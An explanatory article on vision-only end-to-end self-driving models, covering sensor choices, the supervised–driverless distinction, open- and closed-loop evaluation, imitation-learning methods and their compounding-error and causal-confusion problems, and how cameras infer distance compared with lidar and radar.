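# Vision-only end-to-end driving models: what has been shown and what remains unproven

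## What is a vision-only end-to-end driving model?

A vision-only end-to-end driving model is a neural network that takes images from a car's cameras and returns a path for the car to follow, or steering and speed commands. The car has no lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light, and no radar, which measures distance and closing speed from reflected radio waves. The model may still use readings of the car's own speed, acceleration and satellite position, since those describe the car and not the street around it. The best-known developer is the carmaker Tesla, which told its shareholders that its approach is based on "a camera-only architecture with neural networks", which it trains on data from millions of vehicles (Tesla, 2025).

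The alternative is a multi-sensor system, which uses cameras together with lidar, radar or both. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has driven more than 200 million miles this way without a human driver, and its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) states that cameras "aren't enough". Much of the interest in using cameras alone comes from their lower cost, which could make self-driving a feature of ordinary cars if cameras prove sufficient. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, estimate that the hardware on a Waymo vehicle costs about ten times as much as that on a comparable Tesla.

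### One pedestrian, two designs

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, about 14 metres per second, when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van.

A modular stack, a driving system built from separately designed parts, handles the event in the sequence that Nebot and Berrio Perez describe. The sensors collect raw data, and a localisation layer compares the data with a map to work out where the car is. The perception module detects the pedestrian and outputs a labelled box with a position and velocity. The prediction module forecasts the next few seconds and estimates that, at this walking speed, the pedestrian will be in the car's lane in about a second. The planning module chooses a response, such as braking hard within the lane, and the control module converts it into brake pressure and a steering angle. Each module passes the next a compact summary that an engineer can read.

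Those summaries also lose information. Just before the pedestrian comes into full view, the image may hold a hint, such as a shoe under the van's bumper or a shadow on the road. A detector that needs more than a hint reports nothing, and the planner, which receives only boxes, has no reason to slow down. In *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, a survey of more than 270 papers, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out that errors compound along the chain and that the modules pursue different goals. Engineers tune a detector for average precision over many objects, so missing the pedestrian behind the van may lower its score no more than missing one on the far pavement, even though the first miss matters far more for planning.

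In an end-to-end model, the same camera frames enter a network trained as a whole. Chen and colleagues define such a system as a "fully differentiable" program that takes raw sensor data and produces a plan or control commands. "Differentiable" means that training can trace an error in the final path back through every stage of the calculation and adjust all the stages together. The stages pass along long lists of numbers instead of boxes and labels. If the drivers in the training data slowed down when a shoe showed under a van, the network can learn to slow down for that pattern too, even if nothing inside it corresponds to "pedestrian".

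The modular design has the advantage, however, when engineers need to find out why a car failed to brake for a pedestrian. They can check the log to see whether the detector missed the pedestrian or the forecast had the pedestrian standing still. With an end-to-end model, they may have only a bad path and a very large number of learned weights to examine. Critics call this a black box, but an end-to-end model does not have to be one. Chen and colleagues point out that several leading research systems keep recognisable modules for perception and prediction and train them all together for the final plan. Designs therefore vary in how much of the task one network learns.

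### Sensors and design are separate choices

Whether cameras are enough and whether one learned network should do the whole driving task are separate questions, though public debate usually merges them by setting Tesla against Waymo. End-to-end driving dates back to ALVINN, a 1988 network that took input from both a camera and a laser range finder. Tesla made the two choices years apart. It began leaving radar out of new cars in 2021, and according to Nebot and Berrio Perez, it replaced its hand-written driving rules with a single network only in 2024, with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software.

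Two more companies provide examples of other possible combinations. Wayve, a London developer, sells driving software to carmakers, and Mobileye, an Israeli company, supplies driver-assistance technology.

| | End-to-end model | Modular stack |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-only | Tesla's FSD | Mobileye's camera subsystem, run by itself |
| Multi-sensor | Wayve's software in Nissan's prototypes | Mobileye's complete driverless design |

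Tesla's system is the clearest case. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports that Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, describes one network in which training signals run from the controls back to the sensor inputs. Those inputs are several cameras, navigation maps and data on the car's motion. Tesla's *AI & Robotics* page also refers to end-to-end training of the driving policy, the learned rule that maps what the vehicle senses to what it does. Recent versions also use sound, so they are not strictly "vision-only", though a microphone is not a substitute for lidar.

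Wayve's slides, presented by Fabris, describe its product as an end-to-end system that is "sensor and silicon agnostic", so a carmaker can choose the sensors. Nissan's prototypes with Wayve's software carry 11 cameras, five radars and a lidar, according to S&P Global's *Nissan unveils ProPILOT featuring AI in Ariya prototypes*, with a launch in Japan due in fiscal 2027. The lidar serves a Nissan perception system that works alongside Wayve's software, so although the car is multi-sensor, Wayve's network may not receive the lidar data.

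Mobileye develops modular systems both with cameras alone and with additional sensors. Mobileye's *Compound AI* explains that the company develops perception, planning and actuation independently. Its *AV Safety Demands True Redundancy* describes two test fleets, one with only cameras and one with only radar and lidar. The camera subsystem can therefore drive on its own, but Mobileye does not offer it as a complete driverless car. In the finished vehicle, it is the main system and the radar and lidar subsystem is a back-up.

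Waymo is harder to classify. In 2024 Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, described both Waymo and Mobileye as "compound" systems. But Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that fuses camera, lidar and radar data and that engineers can train end to end, with error signals passing through all of it. The model also outputs explicit objects and road elements, and a separate onboard layer checks every path it proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and can block it. One component of the model is there to help the car react quickly. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, explained it with nearly the same example as above, an object appearing from behind a parked car, and said that "milliseconds really matter". A car at 50 km/h travels seven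 metres in half a second.

Waymo objects to *pure* end-to-end systems, in which the network's output goes directly to the vehicle's controls. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's Thirumalai says the company found that such systems could not meet its safety bar at the scale it operates. Waymo's 200 million miles do not quite settle which sensors are needed, though the company argues that they do. The vehicles that drove those miles combine cameras, lidar and radar, so the record is good evidence that the combination works but shows little about how the same software would have driven on cameras alone. Answering that would take a comparison in which only the sensors differ and the network, data and training stay the same, which Waymo's post does not offer. Comparing Waymo's record with Tesla's cannot isolate the effect of the sensors either, because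 the two also differ in maps, safety checks and service areas.

### Supervised and driverless driving

SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes the scale of automation that the industry uses. At Level 0 the person does all the driving. At Level 1 the software controls either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it controls both while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 the software drives under set conditions and the person may look away, but must take over on request. At Level 4 the software needs nobody to take over within its limits, and at Level 5 it has no such limits. The levels describe who is responsible for what, not how well the software drives, so a Level 2 system may drive more smoothly than a Level 4 one.

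The most important distinction for the evidence is between supervised driving, where a person must be ready to take over, and driverless driving, where nobody in the vehicle has that duty. Tesla does both. The software it sells to car owners can steer, change lanes and turn at junctions almost anywhere, but Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* page warns that its features "require active driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous". Tesla's *Form 10-K* (2025) also says the driver is responsible for staying fully engaged, so the software is SAE Level 2. The industry often uses "L2++" for systems that handle nearly a whole trip while a driver supervises, but SAE has no such level.

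Tesla's Robotaxi service started in Austin in June 2025 with a safety driver in the passenger seat, so those first rides were not driverless in the sense used here. Unsupervised rides in Dallas and Houston followed in April 2026, according to Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026), and by July Tesla was running the service in seven large US metropolitan areas. Crash figures from supervised cars cannot simply be applied to an unsupervised service, because an attentive driver catches some of the software's mistakes before they become crashes, and an inattentive one may add some.

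Every system also has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and hours it is designed for. Waymo opened in Austin inside a mapped boundary and expanded it as it collected data on local performance. Tesla's supervised product has a far wider domain, with a human as back-up. A developer can lower its crash rate by shrinking the domain, for instance by taking its cars off the road in thick fog, so a crash rate means little without information on where and when the cars drove.

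Companies disagree about whether a supervised product can grow into a driverless one. In its slides, Wayve promises software that scales from "L2+ to L4". Waymo calls that route a "false summit" because, it argues, human supervisors deal with the situations that a driverless car has to face alone. Tesla's unsupervised rides show that a company can make this transition, but crash records are needed to judge how safely Tesla has done so.

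### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, researchers feed a model a camera recording of a human driving and score the path it proposes, often by its distance from the path the human took. The recording might show a driver braking in time for the pedestrian by the van. If the model proposes braking half a second late, it scores poorly for that moment, but the next frame still shows the street from the position of a driver who braked on time, so the mistake doesn't affect what the model sees next.

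In a closed-loop test, the model's actions change the input it receives next. The late braking leaves the car several metres further along, so the pedestrian fills more of the image and the model must recover from its own mistake. Small errors can build up, as they do on the road. Other traffic can also react to the car, whereas in a replay, as Waymo notes, it does not.

Driving on a real road is a closed-loop test, but it is slow, and nobody can responsibly arrange for thousands of pedestrians to step out from behind vans. Developers therefore also use simulators. Tesla has built one that recreates moments from real drives when a person intervened, so that engineers can test a new model on them. However, a simulator's images and simulated people may not be close enough to real ones. This is a serious concern for a vision-only model because it relies entirely on images.

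### Three meanings of "matching"

The claim that a vision-only model matches a multi-sensor system can mean three very different things: an equal score on a benchmark, an equal crash rate on comparable roads, or equally strong evidence about rare and severe failures. People often cite the first, which is the easiest to show, as if it established the last, which is the hardest.

Benchmark scores are the easiest evidence to get, and benchmarks are the only setting where researchers can easily hold everything but the sensors fixed. But a score is an average over scenes that somebody chose, most of them ordinary. If lidar is worth its cost on an unlit road with a dark object lying across it, adding lidar will barely change the score on a benchmark with few such scenes, so two models with the same score can crash at different rates.

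A fair comparison of crash rates requires fleets that drive on similar streets, at similar hours and in similar weather, with the same degree of supervision and the same definition of a crash. Even then, the overall rate mostly reflects scrapes and low-speed bumps, because most crashes are minor. Two fleets could have the same rate even if one had a fault that kills someone every 50 million miles.

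Ruling out such a fault takes a lot of driving. If a failure occurs at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn), which drops to 5% when n is about 3/r. For a failure that happens once per 100 million miles, roughly the rate of road deaths in the United States, that means about 300 million miles without a failure. Waymo's total driverless mileage, as of its August 2026 post, may not reach that figure. The calculation also strictly applies to only one version of the software, and developers keep changing theirs.

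Developers who use several types of sensor may be able to validate their systems with less data. In *True Redundancy*, Mobileye estimates that validating a system that fuses its sensors early takes hundreds of millions of hours of data for each software update, while its own two-channel design takes tens of thousands. If the camera channel and the radar-and-lidar channel each fail once in 10,000 hours, and fail independently, both will fail together about once in 100 million hours. But the failures may not be independent, since heavy rain can degrade cameras and lidar at the same time, and an oddly shaped obstacle may defeat both channels. Mobileye also sells this design. Still, even partial independence would help, and a car with only cameras has no second channel that uses a different type of sensor. Its developer has to get evidence about rare failures from far more driving, from simulation,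 or from checks on the network itself.

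## How does a network learn to drive from camera images?

Engineers train an end-to-end driving network mainly by having it copy recorded human driving. This works well in situations like those in the recordings, but much less well once the network's mistakes have put the car somewhere the human drivers never went. Most of the training methods below address this problem.

DrivoR, described in *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026), is a convenient model to follow from input to output. Most of its developers are at the research laboratory of Valeo, a car-parts maker. The model has about 40 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small for a current model. Its developers removed or replaced each part and measured the effect on PDMS, the main score of NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. PDMS runs from 0 to 100 and combines collisions,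 staying on the road, progress, time to collision and comfort. The human drivers' paths score 94.8.

### From pixels to tokens

The first stage is an encoder, which converts images into a form the later stages can use. DrivoR's encoder is a vision transformer. It cuts each image into small square patches and turns each patch into a token, a list of a few hundred numbers. The tokens then pass through attention layers. In each layer, the network calculates how relevant every other token is to a given token and mixes in their contents in proportion. This way, the token for a dark patch under a parked van can come to encode that the patch is probably a shoe.

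DrivoR's encoder starts as DINOv2, which Meta had already trained on a huge collection of unlabelled images, and then learns from driving data. The model scores 90.0 with this start, compared with 87.5 when the encoder is pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs and 70.1 when it starts from random values. A simple network that receives the car's own motion but no images scores 65.6 on NAVSIM's test drives. The 70.1 comes from a different part of the benchmark, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model trained from scratch on this amount of driving data gains little from its camera images. A company with recordings from millions of cars may depend less on pretrained encoders.

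Performance also depends on how the pretrained encoder is adapted. Kirby and colleagues got their best result with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. Retraining every weight gave a lower score of 88.4, perhaps because it overwrote useful general features, although they think better-chosen learning rates could close the gap.

Four cameras produce about 16,000 tokens, and the next stage compares every candidate path with every token. With 64 candidates, that is about a million comparisons per layer. To reduce this number, DrivoR adds 16 extra tokens per camera, called registers, which pass through the encoder alongside the patch tokens and collect information from them. The model then discards the patch tokens and keeps only the 64 registers, which leaves 4,096 comparisons per layer. The score falls only slightly, from 90.2 with all the tokens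 to 90.0 with the registers. Averaging neighbouring patches down to 64 tokens gives the same reduction without registers and scored 89.7.

The attention maps show that the front camera's registers specialise, with different registers drawing on the vehicle ahead, the traffic lights or the pavement, while the back camera's registers are nearly all copies of one another. That seems a sensible use of a limited number of tokens, but everything the planner learns from a camera still has to fit in 16 of them. If the compression sometimes dropped a small detail, such as a shoe visible under a van, an average score over mostly ordinary scenes would barely change.

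### Combining the cameras

Many camera-based models combine their images on a bird's-eye-view grid, a map of the ground around the car divided into cells. The network estimates how far away each image feature is and places it in the matching cell. A cyclist who appears partly in each of two images then ends up in one place, and the planner can work in metres. This method requires a lot of computation and depends on accurate distance estimates, since an error puts the cyclist in the wrong cell.

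In *PRIX*, Wozniak, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that a planner can do without this grid. Their camera-only model passes image features directly to the planner, as DrivoR does, and runs at 57 frames per second with 37 million parameters. No step calculates where the cameras point, so the network has to learn from examples how a position in the left-hand image relates to one in the front image. Because the cameras never move relative to the car, that geometry ends up in the learned weights. The weights therefore suit only one arrangement of cameras, and a carmaker that moved a camera would probably have to retrain the model.

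### Speed, route and past frames

Images from a single instant don't show the car's speed or the passenger's destination. DrivoR encodes the car's velocity and acceleration, along with a route command such as "turn left", and adds them to the input of the stage that produces paths. PRIX uses much the same inputs.

Neither model uses past camera frames. This is surprising, because a single frame gives only a clue, from posture, as to whether the pedestrian beside the van is walking or standing still, while two frames half a second apart would show how far the pedestrian had moved. Kirby and colleagues mention past frames as a possible extension. However, Chen and colleagues note that extra frames can make a policy trained by imitation drive worse, and that some leading imitation models use a single frame to avoid this.

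### Three ways to produce a path

The last stage, the decoder, turns tokens into a path. PRIX returns eight points covering the next four seconds, each with a position and a heading. The simplest decoder predicts one path and learns by regression, which means shrinking the distance between its points pₜ and the human driver's points hₜ:

L = Σₜ |pₜ − hₜ|

This fails when there are two good options. Suppose a van blocks the lane, and two seconds later half of the recorded drivers are waiting behind it while the other half have moved three metres sideways to pass. If the network predicts a sideways shift of x metres, its average error is ½x + ½(3 − x), or 1.5 metres for any x between 0 and 3. The loss is therefore no higher at x = 1.5, which takes the car into the corner of the van, than at 0 or 3. If the loss squares the errors, as many do, x = 1.5 has the lowest loss.

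DrivoR avoids this by proposing 64 paths and correcting only the one closest to the human's:

L = minᵢ Σₜ |pᵢₜ − hₜ|

Some candidates can then specialise in waiting and others in passing. The model scores 80.1 with one candidate, 87.6 with eight and 90.0 with 64. Using 128 does not raise the score further.

A decoder with several candidates needs a way to choose between them. This is the whole job of the second type of decoder, which scores a fixed set of paths, often thousands of them, prepared in advance. The network assigns each path τᵢ a cost c(τᵢ) and the car follows the cheapest. Chen and colleagues describe training such a network with a margin, which one can write as

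L = max(0, maxᵢ [c(h) − c(τᵢ) + d(τᵢ, h)])

where h is the human's path and d is the distance between two paths. The loss reaches zero only when the human's path is cheaper than every alternative, by a margin that grows as the alternative gets further away. Engineers can check in advance that a car could physically follow every path in the set. On the other hand, the path the car needs may lie between two entries.

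DrivoR combines the two approaches, since it generates its candidates afresh for each scene and then scores them. The scorer predicts six separate quantities, such as whether a path leads to a collision or leaves the road. It learns them from NAVSIM's own scoring program, which has access to the recorded positions of everyone nearby:

L = Σ꜀ Σᵢ BCE(g꜀(τᵢ), G꜀(τᵢ))

Here g꜀ is the network's prediction of quantity c, G꜀ is the program's answer, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows steeply as the network puts more probability on the wrong answer. Because the six predictions stay separate, an engineer can give more weight to collisions and less to progress without retraining the network.

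One of Kirby and colleagues' experiments complicates the usual argument for end-to-end training. When a single decoder both generated and scored the paths, the model reached only 84.7. The best version uses separate decoders and blocks the scorer's error signal from reaching the path generator, which removes one of the connections that end-to-end training is supposed to exploit. The attention maps suggest that this helps because the model relies mostly on the front camera when generating a path, but often on the side or rear cameras when scoring it.

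The high scores also call for some caution, because the program that supplies DrivoR's training targets also calculates its PDMS. Adding a faster path as a second target raised PDMS from 90.0 to 90.6, since NAVSIM rewards progress, but lowered the score from 39.4 to 37.8 on a newer version of the benchmark that also starts the car from displaced positions. The newer test had only seven scenes, so the drop is weak evidence at most.

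The third type of decoder generates paths by diffusion, the method behind many image generators. Training takes a human path τ₀ and adds random noise ε in stages, so that at stage k the path is

τₖ = √aₖ τ₀ + √(1 − aₖ) ε

with aₖ falling from nearly 1 towards 0. The network learns to recover the noise from the spoiled path and the scene, typically by minimising ‖ε − ε̂(τₖ, k, scene)‖². To plan, the model starts from noisy paths and removes the estimated noise step by step. Different starting points can lead to waiting or to passing, so the model does not need to average them. PRIX starts from typical human paths, which its developers found by clustering the training data, and needs only two steps. Longer schedules, up to 50 steps, made its score worse.

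### Models that use language or predict video

Some recent planners start from a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text. In one design, the model writes out a chain of reasoning about the scene and then outputs the path as more tokens. In another, a diffusion decoder produces the path from the language model's internal features. Researchers hope the model's general knowledge will help with things that driving data rarely contains, such as a handwritten detour sign. These models are large and slow, so Wozniak and colleagues point to work that trains a compact planner to reproduce what a large model has learned.

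Other models predict future video together with the path. Video provides a target for every pixel, so the network has much more to learn from than the few numbers per scene that a path provides. *DriveUniTok* (Xu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) adapts a video generator with about five billion parameters, over 100 times as many as DrivoR, to forecast images, distances and the car's motion together. It reaches a PDMS of 91.5, slightly below DrivoR, so the extra size brings no advantage on this benchmark. It also takes lidar distances as input, so it is not a vision-only model.

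### Why small errors compound

Most of these models learn by behaviour cloning, the plainest form of imitation learning. Given recorded situations s and the human's actions a, training looks for the parameters θ that minimise

E₍ₛ,ₐ₎ [ℓ(πθ(s), a)]

where πθ is the policy and ℓ measures how far its action is from the human's. In practice this is rarely enough for the encoder. Wozniak and colleagues add losses for detecting other road users and for labelling the parts of the scene, which give the network more to learn from but require annotated data.

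Behaviour cloning treats each frame as independent, but in a drive each action changes the next image. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show how errors can compound as a result. If a policy makes a mistake with probability e per step in situations the expert visits, and the loss at each step is at most 1, then its total loss over T steps can exceed the expert's by up to eT². At each step, the policy has a chance of about e of leaving the familiar route for the first time. From then on, the images are unlike anything in its training data, so in the worst case every remaining step goes wrong. Summing e × (T − t) over every step t gives about eT²/2, which is within the eT² bound.

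At ten decisions per second, a minute of driving has 600 steps. If e is one in 10,000, the policy has about a 6% chance of making a mistake during that minute, with an average of 300 steps left afterward. If it doesn't recover, the expected number of bad steps is about 18. If it could get back on course within 20 steps, the number would be 1.2.

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an algorithm that teaches this kind of recovery. The learner drives, the expert records what they would have done in each situation, and the engineers add those labels to the data and train again. After enough rounds, the extra penalty is about u × e × T, where e now measures the learner's mistakes in situations it reaches itself, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the penalty if the expert takes over afterwards.

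One test of DAgger had a linear formula steer a go-kart in a video game, using only images of 25 by 19 pixels, on a track with no barriers. Ordinary behaviour cloning stopped improving even as the human drove more laps, because the laps were nearly identical and none showed how to get back from the edge. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart never fell off the track.

The linear bound depends on u being small. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without some such assumption, no algorithm can avoid the growth with T², even if it can query the expert. When a car has drifted 30 centimetres within its lane, u is small because a good driver can correct the drift in a second or two. But if the car is already too close to the pedestrian to stop, no expert can undo the mistake, so learning to recover does not help.

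Steering raises a further difficulty because it is continuous, so every prediction is at least slightly off. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that a copied policy's error can grow exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even in a system where disturbances die out on their own, if the policy is smooth and has no randomness beyond simple added noise. Their proof uses two systems that look almost alike along the expert's route but need different corrections away from it, and the learner cannot determine from the recordings which system it is in. The theorem establishes that such systems exist, but errors may grow more slowly for a car on a road.

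The same work suggests some remedies. Diffusion policies did better in its simulations, and better still when they carried out several actions before planning again. Behaviour cloning also works if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough around the ideal route. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) builds on the ideas of carrying out several actions at a time and spreading out the data. A driving model that plans four seconds ahead but replaces the plan at the next frame gets only part of the benefit of the first. Spread-out data is the more promising remedy for driving, but human drivers seldom stray across their lane, so their recordings contain little of it.

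DrivoR's results differ widely between the two kinds of test. Its final version scores 93.7 on NAVSIM, close to the human figure. In HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator rebuilt from real street images, it completed 49.8% of the route on average, the best result among the models its developers compared. Compounding errors are probably part of the reason for the gap, but the model also faced new places, artificial images and deliberately difficult traffic in HUGSIM.

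### Causal confusion

A policy can also match the human's actions for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera that films both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking almost perfectly from the light, so it may never learn to look for pedestrians. A network that relies on the light won't brake when it drives the car itself, because the light comes on only once the car is braking.

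Testing on held-out recordings does not catch this error, because the light and the brake coincide there too. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V in which researchers trained two otherwise identical policies, one with the car's past positions and one without. The policy with the history predicted held-out human actions better. But when it drove, it covered about half the distance the other policy did, needed more than twice as many interventions (2.9 against 1.3) and had nearly twice as many collisions, although the collision counts varied widely.

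The likely explanation is that human driving is smooth, so repeating the previous action is an excellent prediction in nearly every frame, but it fails in the most important ones, such as when a pedestrian appears. Giving the network the car's speed can have the same effect. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes an "inertia problem" in which the policy learns to associate low speed with not accelerating, because a stopped car in the training data nearly always stays stopped in the next frame. The policy then struggles to set off again when the light turns green.

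The simplest remedy is to give the network a single frame, but that makes it hard to tell how other road users are moving. Some developers keep the history and try to weaken the shortcut. Chen and colleagues describe one model that hides the car's past motion in half of its training examples, and others that give extra weight to moments when the driver's action changes. More data of the same kind does not necessarily help, since the shortcut works just as well in a bigger collection of smooth drives. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), nobody has shown that a fix for one form of the problem works for another, except for the resource-intensive option of asking the expert during training.

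### Teaching a network to recover

The easiest way to teach a network to recover from mistakes is to create synthetic images of them. Engineers shift the camera's viewpoint to one side, as if the car had drifted, and train the network to steer back. *RAP* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) does this without realistic graphics. It redraws recorded scenes with plain boxes for vehicles and lines for road markings, and trains the encoder to produce similar features for a drawing and the matching photograph. This produced over 500,000 extra samples, some from a displaced car and some from the viewpoint of other vehicles. With this data, the camera-only version of the DiffusionDrive planner rose from 86.0 to 89.2 PDMS, and a stronger planner, iPad, rose from 91.7 to 92.5. However, only about 8,500 of the samples showed a displaced car, so much of the gain may have come from the greater variety of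 scenes.

Interactive correction, as in DAgger, produces real mistakes and real corrections, but it is awkward on a public road because someone would have to let a poor policy drive while recording what they would have done instead. Chen and colleagues describe two ways around this. One replaces the human with a control algorithm, and the other asks the expert only when a second network predicts that the policy is about to stray.

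A simulator can provide a more convenient expert, a "privileged" teacher that reads the exact position of every vehicle and the state of every traffic light. The teacher can therefore learn to drive well without interpreting images. It then supervises a student that receives only sensor data, and it can label any situation the student gets into, as often as needed. *Learning to drive from a world on rails* (2021) applies a related idea to driving logs. It replays the other traffic exactly as recorded, calculates how good each possible action would have been, and uses those values to train a policy that drives from sensor input alone.

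The teacher's extra information can also mislead the student. If the teacher brakes for a pedestrian who is still completely hidden by the van, the student is trained to brake when nothing in its images shows why. It may learn to ignore such examples or to associate braking with something irrelevant, like the colour of the van. Traffic lights pose a milder version of the problem because they take up very few pixels.

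Reinforcement learning trains a policy without an expert to imitate. The policy tries actions, receives rewards for good results and penalties for bad ones, and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. In 2024 Chen and colleagues knew of no end-to-end driving model trained this way that could compete with imitation. Since then, developers have had more success using it as a second stage, after initial training by imitation. Xu and colleagues sample a group of possible futures for each scene, score the resulting paths with NAVSIM's program, and make the better-than-average ones more likely. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes a policy that trains interactively inside a learned simulator and afterwards has fewer collisions and completes more scenarios than a strong end-to-end model without that training. Both results come from simulation.

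### Practice in reconstructed and learned simulators

A policy that learns from cameras needs a simulator that can produce convincing images from wherever the car ends up. One way to build such a simulator is reconstruction, which fits a three-dimensional model to a recorded drive. The model is often made of millions of small coloured blobs, a method known as Gaussian splatting. The images can look almost like photographs close to the recorded route, but further away they have gaps where the new view includes things no camera recorded. Waymo (2026), in its post on the Waymo World Model, gives these visual breakdowns as a reason for using a fully learned simulator.

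A learned simulator, or world model, predicts the next image from the previous images and the car's action. NVIDIA gives the example of a right turn at a junction where the recorded car went straight. A world model can generate the side street, but only by inventing it. The invented street may look plausible but lack something important. Chen and colleagues warn that predicted images easily omit small details such as traffic lights.

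comma.ai, a company that sells a driver-assistance device for ordinary cars, has put this method into a product. Its post *openpilot 0.11* describes a driving policy that learned entirely inside a world model. An independent overview, *comma.ai openpilot*, dates the release to 17 March 2026. The world model has two billion parameters and learned from 2.5 million minutes of driving video, nearly five years' worth. It works with two camera views, one narrow and one wide, and generates up to seven seconds of driving at five frames per second.

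Training starts in a simulator with two seconds of a real drive, after which the policy steers and sets the speed. Engineers add disturbances, such as steering delays, so that the car drifts from the human's route. The world model also receives one second of video from later in the drive, which it uses to infer the actions that would take the car from its present position to that later point. The policy learns to copy those actions. This is close to DAgger, with the world model providing both the simulated road and the expert actions. It is not strictly reinforcement learning, because training uses no reward.

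comma.ai's previous simulator warped real images to imitate a change in position. It could represent only small changes in speed, so the policy had few chances to practise returning to a sensible speed on a motorway. The policy also learned to "cheat" by using flaws in the images. One can see how this might happen: if warping leaves a telltale blur on one side, the blur reveals which way the car has moved, and the policy can steer by it without looking at the road. That shortcut has the same structure as the dashboard light, and it is useless in a real car.

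The company argues that learned simulators will become more accurate with more data and computing power, and its measurements support this, as image quality improved with both. It also argues that a policy smaller than its simulator will not learn to exploit the simulator's flaws. That is still a hypothesis, because a learned simulator produces artifacts of its own. The simulator's images are also only 256 by 128 pixels, so a distant pedestrian is just a few pixels wide.

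comma.ai tested the policy in several ways. Engineers started it at different speeds on an empty simulated motorway, and it settled on a suitable speed more reliably than earlier versions. They also pushed the simulated car one metre to the left or right and let the policy steer back, and found that recovery from disturbances improved as training went on. Outside the simulator, the evidence comes from customers. Users of the development version came to prefer the policy's own speed control to openpilot's adaptive cruise control, and comma.ai says the car reacts noticeably better around parked cars. Drivers' preferences do say something about real roads, which the simulator tests cannot, but a comfortable system can still fail in rare situations, and comma.ai gives no crash or takeover rates in the post.

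## What do lidar and radar measure that cameras must infer?

The camera-only models described so far must infer every distance from images. A camera measures how much light of each colour arrives from each direction, but not how far that light has travelled. A 1.7-metre-tall pedestrian 50 metres away appears as tall in the image as a 0.85-metre-tall figure 25 metres away.

Lidar measures distance directly by timing the echo of a laser pulse. The echo from a pedestrian 50 metres away returns in about a third of a microsecond. A timing error of one nanosecond shifts the measured distance by 15 centimetres, whether the pedestrian is 20 or 200 metres away. Radar also measures distance, and it can measure closing speed because an approaching object raises the frequency of the radio echo (the Doppler effect).

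| | Camera | Most lidars | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Measured finely | Measured finely, with gaps between beams | Measured coarsely |
| Distance | Inferred | Measured | Measured |
| Closing speed | Inferred | Inferred from successive scans | Measured |
| Colour, text, signals | Measured | Missing | Missing |

### The limits of lidar and radar

Every self-driving car needs cameras, since lidar can locate a traffic light but cannot tell red from green, so the practical question is what lidar and radar add.

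Lidar points get sparser with distance because the beams spread out. Beuck, Nguyen and Dhakal (2026), in *CLOCs-R*, describe a scene in which a car 14 metres away returned about 2,000 laser points and a car 63 metres away returned 39. They also note that SECOND, a well-known lidar detector, misses many distant cars that return fewer than ten points. A pedestrian is much smaller than a car, so the number of points it returns drops to a handful at a shorter distance.

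Automotive radar has a range of 250 metres or more and works better in darkness and bad weather, but its returns are sparse and noisy. Most units also give no reliable height, so a bridge over the road can look like an obstacle on it. Newer "4D" radars do measure height, but *Horizon3D* (2026) describes their data as much sparser and noisier than lidar's.

Radar measures speed only along the line of sight. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van walks across that line, so at first the radar measures almost the same closing speed for both. Once the software subtracts the vehicle's own motion, a stopped car, a guardrail and a road sign all have a measured speed of zero, so a filter that removes signs may also remove the stopped car. The speed readings are still valuable, and Beuck and colleagues cite a radar-only detector whose score fell from 38.0 to 29.1 without them.

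### Getting distance from images

One clue to distance is where an object meets the ground. If the road is flat and the camera sits at height h, feet that appear y pixels below the horizon are at distance

Z = fh / y

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels, a measure of how strongly it magnifies. With f = 1,000 and h = 1.5 metres, a pedestrian 50 metres away has feet 30 pixels below the horizon. But if the road there is half a metre higher than the car assumes, the feet appear only 20 pixels below the horizon and the formula gives 75 metres. It also fails when a parked van hides the feet.

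Known object sizes give a second estimate of distance. An object of true height H that spans p pixels vertically is at distance Z = fH / p, where f is the focal length in pixels. If f is 1,000, a 1.7-metre pedestrian who spans 34 pixels is 50 metres away. If the network mistakes a 1.2-metre child at that distance for a 1.7-metre adult, it puts the child at 71 metres.

A camera can also use motion to estimate time to impact. When a car travels at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian 50 metres ahead, the pedestrian's image grows from 34 pixels to nearly 40 in half a second. Dividing half a second by that growth of about 16% gives roughly three seconds to impact, and the calculation doesn't require the pedestrian's height. Sideways shifts between frames reveal the distance of stationary objects, but a point directly on the car's path, where distance matters most, does not shift. *Dash2Sim* (2026) reconstructed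 street scenes from a moving camera and checked them against lidar. The median error within 20 metres was 26 centimetres, but this is a favourable case because it covers only daytime scenes and the points the method managed to reconstruct.

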